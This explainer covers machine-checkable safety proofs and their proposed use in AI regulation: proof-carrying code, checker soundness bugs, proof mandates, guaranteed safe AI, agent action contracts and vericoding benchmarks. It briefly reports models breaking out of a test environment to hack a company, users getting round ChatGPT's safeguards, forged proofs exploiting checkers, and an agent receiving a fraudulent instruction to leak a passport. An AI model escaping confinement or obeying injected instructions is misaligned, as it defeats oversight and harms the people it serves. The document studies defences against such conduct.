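# Machine-checkable safety proofs in AI regulation and international agreements

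## What is a machine-checkable safety proof?

A machine-checkable safety proof is a mathematical argument that a computer system meets a stated safety requirement, written in enough detail for a simple program to confirm every step. Researchers founded a field for proving properties of hardware and software in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) recount in *Provably safe systems*.

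Two proposals would use such proofs in governing AI. Under a *proof mandate*, the law would allow an advanced AI system to run, take an action or perform a computation only with a checked proof of compliance. Under the other proposal, rival states might use proofs to confirm quickly that each is complying with an international agreement, without having to trust each other. Both proposals borrow from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique for safely running software from an untrusted source.

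### A cap on computing

Suppose a data centre has a monthly allowance, `cap`, of 100 units of computing. A small program, the scheduler, keeps a running total called `used`. When a request arrives, the scheduler checks whether `used + request ≤ cap`. If so, it runs the job and adds the job's size to `used`. Otherwise it refuses the job and leaves `used` unchanged. With 70 units used, a request for 20 would bring the total to 90, so the scheduler accepts it. A request for 40 would bring the total to 110, so the scheduler refuses it.

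In English, the safety requirement is "never exceed the allowance". A *specification* is the exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Here, it is that `used ≤ cap` after any sequence of requests.

The proof uses induction, which means showing that the statement holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. At the start, `used` is 0, and 0 ≤ 100. Now suppose that `used ≤ cap` when a request arrives. The scheduler accepts the request only if `used + request ≤ cap`, so the new total is within the cap. If the scheduler refuses the request, the total stays the same and is still within the cap. The statement therefore holds after every request, regardless of how many arrive or how large they are.

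A *formal proof* is the same argument written as a chain of logical steps so precise that a computer can check each one. People usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that helps to build the proof and then checks it. Lean is a widely used one, and also a programming language. In Lean the central step of the argument looks like this:

```
def step (cap used request : Nat) : Nat :=
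  if used + request ≤ cap then used + request else used

theorem step_safe (cap used request : Nat) (h : used ≤ cap) :
    step cap used request ≤ cap := by
  unfold step
  split
  · assumption
  · exact h
```

The first two lines are the scheduler's rule. The theorem is that if `used` is within the cap before a request (hypothesis `h`), it is within the cap afterwards. The rest is the proof. `split` separates the case where the request is accepted from the case where it is refused. The scheduler's own test proves the first case, and `h` proves the second. A few more lines would extend the result to a list of requests.

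The theorem is about a number called `used`, so it applies to the data centre only if that number records all the work done. The data centre can exceed its allowance while the theorem remains true if a job asks for 20 units and consumes 60, if somebody starts a job without going through the scheduler, or if a mid-month reboot resets the counter to 0. Two copies of the scheduler might also handle separate requests for 20 units at the same instant. If both read 70 from the counter, compute 90 and approve the request, the machines do 110 units of work while the counter shows 90.

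The proof also assumes that totals can grow without limit, because `Nat` in the Lean code stands for the natural numbers. A typical processor adds in 64 bits and wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 50 units with 70 already used gives a total of 20. The scheduler accepts this enormous request, and `used ≤ cap` still holds.

### Why checking is cheap

The scheduler's proof took no ingenuity because the statement to prove by induction was the specification itself. Larger programs usually need intermediate statements that somebody has to invent, and no general procedure finds a proof for every correct program. Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search problem, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed.

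Checking a formal proof requires no search, because each step names the rule it uses and the earlier steps the rule applies to. A *proof checker* only has to compare each step with its rule. The checker for Metamath, another proof system, is 300 lines of Python, according to Tegmark and Omohundro, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

Proofs can be very long, and long proofs can take a while to check. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, produces a test file of 5.9 gigabytes. In Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, the official checker takes 33.7 minutes of standardised processor time on that file, and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds. Both are still very little compared with the labour of the mathematicians who wrote the library.

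The recipient of a proof therefore need not trust its author. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, because a small checker examines the proof in the same way whether a person, an automatic tool or an AI produced it. A sound checker will reject an invalid proof, whether the error is careless or deliberate. The main attraction for AI is that a regulator who could never follow the reasoning of a highly capable system could still check a proof that the system wrote.

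### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced proof-carrying code to solve a problem with operating systems. The kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, can work faster if applications install small pieces of their own code in it, but one bad instruction there can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee required whoever supplies the code to show that it is safe.

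The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, called its *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. It also contains the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which the recipient promises will be true whenever it calls the program. The supplier writes a program, computes its verification condition, proves it, and sends the program with the proof. The recipient then computes the verification condition itself from the program it received, checks that the proof proves exactly that statement, and runs the program only if it does.

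The recomputation is what ties the proof to the code, and the scheduler shows how. The procedure starts from the requirement at the end of the program, `used ≤ cap`, and works backwards. Where the program changes a variable, the procedure substitutes the new value. Where the program branches, it writes one condition for each branch. For the scheduler it yields this, for all values of `used`, `request` and `cap`:

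> If `used ≤ cap`, then both of the following hold:
> if `used + request ≤ cap`, then `used + request ≤ cap`;
> if `used + request > cap`, then `used ≤ cap`.

Both parts are trivially true, so the proof is short. Suppose the supplier then deletes the test, so that the scheduler accepts everything, but leaves the old proof in the package. The recipient's computation now produces a different statement: if `used ≤ cap`, then `used + request ≤ cap`. The old proof does not prove this statement, and no new proof can, because 70 and 40 make it false.

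*Proof-Carrying Code*, a companion paper by Necula, concludes that the recipient either detects tampering or is not harmed by it, because any altered package that passes the check still obeys the policy. The paper also extends the method to programs with loops. The supplier must attach an invariant to each loop, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. The verification condition then requires a proof that the invariant is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For a scheduler that loops over incoming requests, `used ≤ cap` is such an invariant, and the proof is the induction given earlier.

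Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small routines that select network traffic for an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish. They wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions in hand-tuned machine code. When their prover needed no human help, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds. The kernel's checker, about five pages of C, validated each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds.

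After that single check, the filters ran at full speed, about ten times faster than filters for the standard system of the time, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran. The researchers calculated that one filter's extra speed made up for the time spent on validation after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on their network.

These programs were very small, and the filters had no loops. Necula and Lee called their prover a toy and had to add facts of arithmetic to it when it got stuck. Necula doubted that proving finished programs one by one would scale to realistic sizes, and had more hope for compilers that would generate the proof while translating the program.

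Later researchers applied the approach to other policies. *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, by Gilmore and Prowse, is the closest to the computing cap. It describes Java programs that carry proofs of bounds on the resources they consume. The recipient's machine checks each proof after download and blocks any program that fails the recipient's resource policy. Tools that derive verification conditions are also in use today. A presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, lists Aeneas as one such tool. Aeneas translates programs in the language Rust into Lean for verification.

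### What remains to be trusted

A recipient who need not trust the supplier must still trust the hardware, software and assumptions that the proof depends on, called the *trusted base*. Necula includes in it the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. The policy contains a description of the processor, which Necula and Lee deliberately kept simple. It models 64-bit addition faithfully, including wrap-around, but omits the cache, timing and interrupts because they thought a complete description would be too complex to trust. This is sensible for a policy about memory access, but might not be for a policy against leaking secrets, since an attacker can sometimes infer secrets from timing alone.

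A program described as "verified" can still have bugs in code that its proofs don't cover. In the March 2026 slides *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and then proved the result correct "for every possible input". The following month, *Who Watches the Watchers* described two bugs in the verified program, lean-zip. One was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which used a size from an untrusted file without checking it. Nobody had proved any theorem about that module. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs run. All proofs about such programs assume that the runtime is correct. Neither bug was in the part that the proofs covered, which is good evidence for the method.

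The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a serious flaw in its kernel, the small core that checks proofs (Lean FRO, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026). The kernel skipped part of the check on one unusual kind of definition, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of any statement, true or false. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the fault was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

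The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Here it worked only in part. The main independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Lean FRO warned that a single forged proof could exploit both. The false proof at the centre of the episode, a supposed disproof of the famous unsolved Collatz conjecture, passed a week-old version of nanoda.

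A regulator would have to expect forged proofs, which mathematicians rarely encounter, because companies would have a financial stake in the checker's result. One way to harden a checker is to test it on invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena tests each checker on 97 of them. The official checker now rejects them all, but several independent checkers still accept at least one. Another way is to prove theorems about the checker itself, as *Lean4Lean* (2026) aims to do. Its checker is written in Lean and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official one.

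### Formal proofs, cryptographic proofs and attestations

In AI governance debates, the word "proof" also covers two things that are not proofs about code. The broader one is verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. The survey includes such different problems as locating a chip, confirming what a cluster of chips has computed, and establishing a model's properties.

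A formal proof about code covers every possible run of a program. It gives no information about which program a particular machine is running.

A cryptographic proof of computation concerns one run of a program. Whoever runs the program produces a short string along with the output, and anyone can use the string to confirm that the program gives that output, usually much faster than by rerunning it. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this while revealing nothing else about the data. The data centre could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its request log, then prove that the scheduler, run on the log with that fingerprint, ends with `used` at 90, without revealing who asked for what. The proof does not show that the program is safe. A scheduler with its test deleted could end with `used` at 110, and a proof of that result would be just as valid. The verifier must also trust that certain mathematical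 problems are too hard for a cheat to solve, that the software correctly encodes the computation, and that the log is complete. Proofs of training apply the same idea to the computation that produces an AI model.

An *attestation* is a signed report from a hardware device about what it is running or has run. Usually, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. An inspector who has checked the scheduler's formal proof can compare that scheduler's fingerprint with the signed one to confirm that the chip loaded this scheduler and no other. Without the proof, she would know only which program the chip loaded. She also has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the key, and the chip's resistance to tampering by an owner who has it in a laboratory. Necula made a similar point in the 1990s about signed software,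 where a signature relies on the authority of someone who may be trusted but can still make mistakes.

The three kinds of evidence work best together, and some proposals combine them. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" are secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies, and they could use signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and proof-carrying code. But even all three together would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

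### Tests, audits and safety cases

Most assurance today comes from other methods, such as testing, which runs the system on chosen inputs. Testing the scheduler with requests for 20 and 40 checks only those two cases, and a thousand more tests with ordinary job sizes would still miss the wrap-around at 2⁶⁴. But a test runs the real program on a real processor, so it can expose faults in the runtime or hardware that a proof assumes are absent.

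An audit is an examination by people, who might read the scheduler's code, compare its log with the electricity bill and ask staff about machines missing from the inventory. Auditors can discover that the counter does not record all the work, which no proof about the counter could show. Their findings depend on their skill, independence and access, and usually concern a past period.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence of any kind, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A formal proof can be one piece of that evidence. For the data centre, the top claim might be that it will stay within its monthly allowance. Under that claim, the formal proof would be evidence that the scheduler enforces the cap, an attestation would be evidence that this scheduler is the one running, and meter readings and an audit would be evidence that the counter records all work. People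 still have to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the top claim, because a proof checker cannot do that.

Some researchers fear that AI will advance too quickly for human review to keep up. In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it before laws and institutions can adapt in stages; people use the term for periods ranging from days to a few years. Auditors might then finish reviewing a system after its successors had already replaced it, and they might no longer understand what they were reviewing. This concern motivates the search for safety assurances that a simple program can check before a system runs, even if the system is far more capable than the people relying on the check.

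## What have advocates asked regulators to require?

The most far-reaching proposal for a proof mandate comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who heads Beneficial AI Research. They model it on drug approval in the United States, where a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets certain safety standards before selling it. Under their proposal, society would agree on standards for potentially harmful AI systems, and developers would have to prove that their systems meet them before deployment.

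However, no official would need to read the application. The law would require every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that its machines run only code that carries a proof of compliance. Enforcement would be automatic, and the companies that sell and deploy AI would have to find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro hope this would push those companies to invest in safety research, as the FDA pushes drug companies to pay for clinical trials.

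Drug approval is a better comparison for who has to show safety than for how they have to show it. A clinical trial provides statistical evidence from a sample of patients, and regulators approve drugs with known side effects if the benefits outweigh them. A proof checker only tests whether a proof is valid, not whether benefits outweigh risks. Other advocates agree that the developer should have to show safety, but some would accept evidence much more like a clinical trial.

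### A gate at every step

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provably compliant system* for any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets formal specifications. They stack these systems in layers, with hardware at the bottom. Most advanced AI runs on chips called GPUs, and a compliant GPU could run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specifications.

*Provable contracts*, enforced by secure hardware, would govern the actions of drones, robots, GPUs and factories. These contracts generalise the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment automatically once its conditions hold. *Provable meta-contracts* would govern how people create and change contracts. A meta-contract might set a voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values.

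In the data-centre example, a provable contract would prevent the machines from running any job that took the monthly total past the cap of 100 units. A meta-contract might allow the cap to rise to 150 only if both the operator and the regulator signed. An ordinary law would punish the operator for exceeding the cap, but Tegmark and Omohundro want to make exceeding it physically impossible. This requires chips that resist tampering by their owners.

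They illustrate the scheme with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads propaganda through social media bots. Tegmark and Omohundro would demand a proof at six points, which the attackers would meet in roughly this order:

1. Chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked provable safety checks.
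2. The GPUs in a data centre would not run an AI program without certification that it was safe.
3. An AI system for biochemical design would not synthesise a design unless it was provably safe for humans.
4. A DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety.
5. A drone's control system would not let it fly without one.
6. Bots could not manipulate social media without "proof of humanness".

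A group that got past one gate, perhaps by running a stolen model on old chips, would still face the others. The gates need very different kinds of proof. The second is the closest to proof-carrying code as Necula designed it. The third and fourth need a formal specification of which molecules harm people. At the fifth, a proof that a drone will keep to its flight path would not cover its cargo. The sixth needs only a credential showing that a person is behind the account, not a theorem about code.

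Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They note that controlling the chip sector could also limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI.

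### Limits on risk

A proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe has to cover what the DNA could do after it leaves the machine, as well as the machine's code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that includes those outside effects. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

In their framework, a guaranteed safe system depends on three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. For DNA synthesis, the specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins and accept sequences useful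 for health. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The system would then have to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

As that example suggests, the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, rather than a formal proof that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that bound, if the estimate converges as the verifier uses more computing. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can run for a limited time and then report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unexamined. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

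Even a bound of zero holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If a proof covers the system's next *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if the proof is flawless, this guarantee weakens the longer the system runs. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps, but only about 37 per cent over 10,000.

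Dalrymple and colleagues argue in a research agenda that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate a quantitative safety guarantee, with evidence that justifies high confidence in it. They consider tests alone inadequate because testers can miss serious faults. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

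A numerical guarantee also lets society decide how much risk to accept. Regulators in other industries use a *societal risk curve*, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A curve for AI might allow an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, and one that kills a thousand people once in a million years. Dalrymple and colleagues say such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation.

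They also claim that their approach makes democratic oversight easier, because the developer has to write down every assumption behind a guarantee, and regulators or the public can then challenge any they find unacceptable. Outsiders have much less to challenge if a company trains and evaluates its system in secret. The claim is convincing for a short specification such as a cap on computing, but less so for a world model of human physiology or the economy, which few people could read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade interpretability against accuracy. For complex systems, oversight would probably mean experts examining the assumptions and reporting to everyone else.

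*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a weaker requirement, closer to how drug approval works. Regulators would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep the risk below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies.

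Formal proof is only one kind of evidence on that list, and the paper notes that few formal safety guarantees exist for the most advanced systems. It also says that if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might need to require developers to use it for all models above a certain capability.

The main difficulty with affirmative safety is quantifying the risk. The paper's precedent is the American nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping human control, so a claim that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would rest largely on judgement. The paper's example limits also don't specify a period, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a far looser limit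 than 1 in 100,000 per century.

### Rules in place of lawsuits

Much of the debate about regulating AI concerns liability. People injured by a product can sue its manufacturer, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. In *Regulating AGI*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, Omohundro considers this system slow and unpredictable but workable for today's AI. He expects it to fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can think about as well as humans.

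A lawsuit needs evidence of what happened and a defendant who can be held accountable. Omohundro argues that an AGI able to defeat ordinary computer security could erase the audit records and act anonymously or make its actions look like someone else's. Tracing the developer would also be hard, because people have downloaded Meta's openly available Llama models more than a billion times and anyone can modify them on consumer hardware.

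One partial remedy Omohundro describes is to require a *provenance* record, a signed history of each model and what it generates. Social media sites, cloud providers and drone makers could refuse models without one. This would restore liability in the parts of the internet that used such records, but victims could still sue only after they had been harmed, and Omohundro would rather prevent the harm.

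His argument is strongest for anonymous users of modified open models and weaker for a large company that runs its own model in its own data centre, where a victim would know whom to sue. Liability would still be useful under a proof mandate, since somebody has to pay when a proof rests on a false assumption.

Another common proposal is to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person approves important decisions. Omohundro calls this ineffective and potentially dangerous. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AGI, and that the approver becomes a target for manipulation, blackmail and bribery. Under his alternative, "Humans-Define-the-Loop", people would write the rules in advance as provable contracts. These contracts would stand between the AGI and any software, hardware or network it acts on, and the AGI would have to prove that each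 proposed action obeys them.

This approach would require a great many contracts. Omohundro suggests that bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, could write contracts for security and correctness properties that many users share. Machines would then check compliance. Omohundro expects AI to help translate textbooks and manuals into formal language, and reports that formal versions are typically 4 to 10 times as long as the originals.

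People remain targets for attackers when they write rules instead of approving actions. An attacker who could no longer gain much by bribing an approver might bribe the author of a contract, because one change to it would affect every action under it. A meta-contract that required several independent bodies to vote on amendments would make this harder.

### Proofs for AI agents

In 2026 several researchers published designs for checking the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email and payment services. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one design in detail. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock. For every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will hold throughout the operation, however the outside world responds. The Airlock itself derives the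 statement to be proved, as the recipient does in proof-carrying code, so the agent cannot substitute an easier theorem.

In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels that score at least 7 out of 10 from an AI judge both sides have agreed on.

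The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no score yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then has the hotel rated. It scores 5, and asking again returns the same score. Later a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock rejects that call too. It rejects both calls because it receives no valid proof, without recognising the conflict of interest or the fraud. Once the hotels and visa are in place, the agent proves that the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the agency's €300 without asking the family.

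This session is an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. They have proved that the contract's constraints hold for any agent, even a malicious one, under stated assumptions about the Airlock and the tools. But a contract can omit something that matters. For example, one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip.

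The contract in this design is a private agreement. A regulator could also use the design by adding its own clauses, although Ciliberto and colleagues do not propose this. They recognise that an agreement can suit both parties but harm other people, and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval before anyone could use an Airlock to enforce them.

A cryptographic proof can do a similar job. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when an action complies. The statement *a = b* becomes (*a − b*)². To require two statements together, one adds their polynomials, and to require at least one of them, one multiplies. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount *a* matches the order *o* and the account *p* matches the supplier's account *s*. The policy then becomes

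> (*a − o*)² + (*p − s*)² = 0.

Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the equation holds, and this proof can keep the figures private. Gabbay cautions that such a certificate does not show that the specification is correct. If a fraudster had put a false account number in the supplier's file, the payment would still get a valid certificate.

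Other designs use the word "proof" more loosely. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes an action that carries a certificate recording the assumptions behind it and who approved it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a certificate that ties an action to its authorisation and to a tamper-evident history. Such records would help an investigator, but they do not logically prove that an action is safe. If a law required "proof-carrying" agents without defining "proof", approval records might be enough to comply.

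### How the mandates differ

| Proposal | What needs showing | When | Who sets the requirement | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Code and device actions meet formal specifications | Before hardware runs the code or a device acts | People, with AI's help, following standards that society agrees on | The hardware refuses |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The system stays within a risk limit, relative to a world model | Before deployment, and possibly again at intervals | Ideally, collective deliberation | No deployment, or a switch to a safe backup |
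| Omohundro | An action obeys a provable contract | Before each action | Standards bodies and other authors of contracts | The action does not happen |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | A tool call preserves the agreed constraints | Before each call | The parties to the contract | The call does not run, and the agent may try again |
| Gabbay | An action satisfies a formal policy | Before each action | Whoever agrees on the policy | The recipient does not accept the action |
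| *Affirmative safety* | Risks are below set limits, by any sound evidence | Before development or deployment | The regulator | The developer may not proceed |

A mandate that covers models requires a guarantee about a whole system before anyone knows what people will ask it to do. This is so hard for large neural networks that Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful deployed systems to consist mostly of ordinary verified code, which AI would help to write. A mandate that covers actions requires a proof only about the next action, so the model can remain a black box, but the mandate protects only against actions that go through the proof check.

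Dangerous behaviour can occur before a product launch, so it matters when a proof is due. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A proof due only at deployment would have come too late. *Affirmative safety* expressly covers development as well. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware rule would also cover training and testing if regulators applied it to every program on a powerful chip. A gate on each action would have helped only if OpenAI had placed it around the test environment.

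The proposals also differ greatly in who would write the specification. Parties to a travel contract know what they want and will bear most of the consequences of a mistake. A specification for every powerful AI system would bind people who had no part in writing it, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues appeal to collective deliberation. It would also have to define much vaguer terms. A limit of "at most €2,000" is easy to formalise, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases.

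### When nobody finds a proof

A program may lack a safety proof either because it is unsafe or because it is safe but the proof is too hard to find. A checker cannot distinguish these cases, so a strict mandate would block both kinds of program.

Tegmark and Omohundro defend strictness with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it. This is reasonable in principle, since a computer has a finite number of states and one could imagine checking them all, but it is little help in practice if the check would take longer than the universe will last. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that a system has a flaw.

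In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody can currently certify it because the conjecture remains an open problem in mathematics.

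In general, no set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program while approving no unsafe one. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then does the forbidden thing if the computation stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. Rules that approved all the safe programs of this kind and none of the unsafe ones would therefore identify every computation that never stops, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. Violations are easier to confirm, because anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see one happen.

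A time limit removes the logical obstacle, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use almost the whole limit on some programs. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on such a checker for a quick answer about a program meant to run for a year.

The theorem should not worry regulators much about ordinary software. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on some he designed to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. He also points out that a gatekeeper does not have to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. A law could name some standard designs with routine proofs and guarantee their admission. Developers who chose an unusual design would risk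 not finding a proof.

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on what the refusal stops. When the Airlock rejects a hotel booking, the agent receives an error message and can try another hotel. If the contract's deadline passes, the Airlock returns the €300 to the family. A self-driving car in traffic cannot simply stop responding, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring such a system to a safe state. They also suggest approvals that expire. If the verifier could not renew an approval in time, the system would shut down or enter a safe mode.

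A mandate could also let an official override a refusal in an emergency. A hospital or power company would probably insist on this. But that official would face the same manipulation and bribery that led Omohundro to reject human approval.

### What lawmakers have taken up

No legislature or regulator appears to have taken up a proof mandate as of October 2026. Some researchers argue that existing law already gives companies a reason to produce proofs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) presents a signed bundle of proofs as "exactly the artefact" that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act call for. That overstates the Act, which by the paper's own description requires documented risk management, traceable decisions, appropriate robustness measures and monitoring after sale. A proof could serve as evidence for some of these, but the paper describes no duty to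 supply one.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for experts to assess by hand, so software will have to do the work of compliance. This is a weaker proposal than a proof mandate, because such software might run tests or inspect records without proving anything.

American states have so far relied on disclosure and audits. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires an independent auditor to check every year, from 2028, whether each of these companies followed its safety plan (The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, 2026). Auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law creates no licence or professional body for them. A proof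 mandate would check a system or action against a public specification, rather than a company against its own plan.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also relies on outside evaluators. According to Tom's Hardware, the government could block only models that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge. The release would go ahead unless the government persuaded the judge to stop it, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would bar developers from deploying a system until they had proved it safe.

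## What could a developer prove today, and would it show that the system is safe?

A law could demand a proof before deployment only if developers could supply one. For ordinary software they increasingly can, because AI systems now write much of the proof. Researchers can also prove narrow facts about small neural networks, and a program can check an AI agent's individual actions against formal rules before allowing them. Nobody can yet prove that a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models of its time, will behave safely. Even a valid proof would be reassuring only if it proved the right statement about an accurate description of the world.

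### Ordinary software

Formal verification has long been expensive because people had to write the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, use an automatic solver for most of the proof, so the model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model has to direct the proof itself. Nine models each had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

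Together, the nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. People usually quote these combined figures, but a developer using only the best single model would have solved 67.5 per cent in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. The tasks were also small, with typical solutions under 100 lines of code.

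Later results depend heavily on the tools and time a model gets. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a rerun of 423 of the Lean tasks on newer models with their reasoning switched off. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6 per cent, and most models had improved little on their predecessors. By contrast, *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that, at small computing budgets, a hybrid verification method raised scores from 15 to 55 per cent on Verina, another set of Lean tasks.

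*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports the highest score. Its system pairs a model with Lean tools, and with Anthropic's Opus 5 it completed all 100 tasks in a software-verification benchmark for about $111. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, it scored 96. A regulator would need the stricter rule, because a developer who may add axioms freely can assume whatever is hard to prove.

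Whole programs are harder to verify than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with several modules and a fixed set of specifications. Within 90 minutes per project, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, wrote and fully verified 27 of them. There were ten projects that no agent completed. The best agent proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on invariants that spanned the whole project.

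In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Companies required to provide proofs would probably do this often. Their software would be somewhat slower, but simpler code is also easier to audit.
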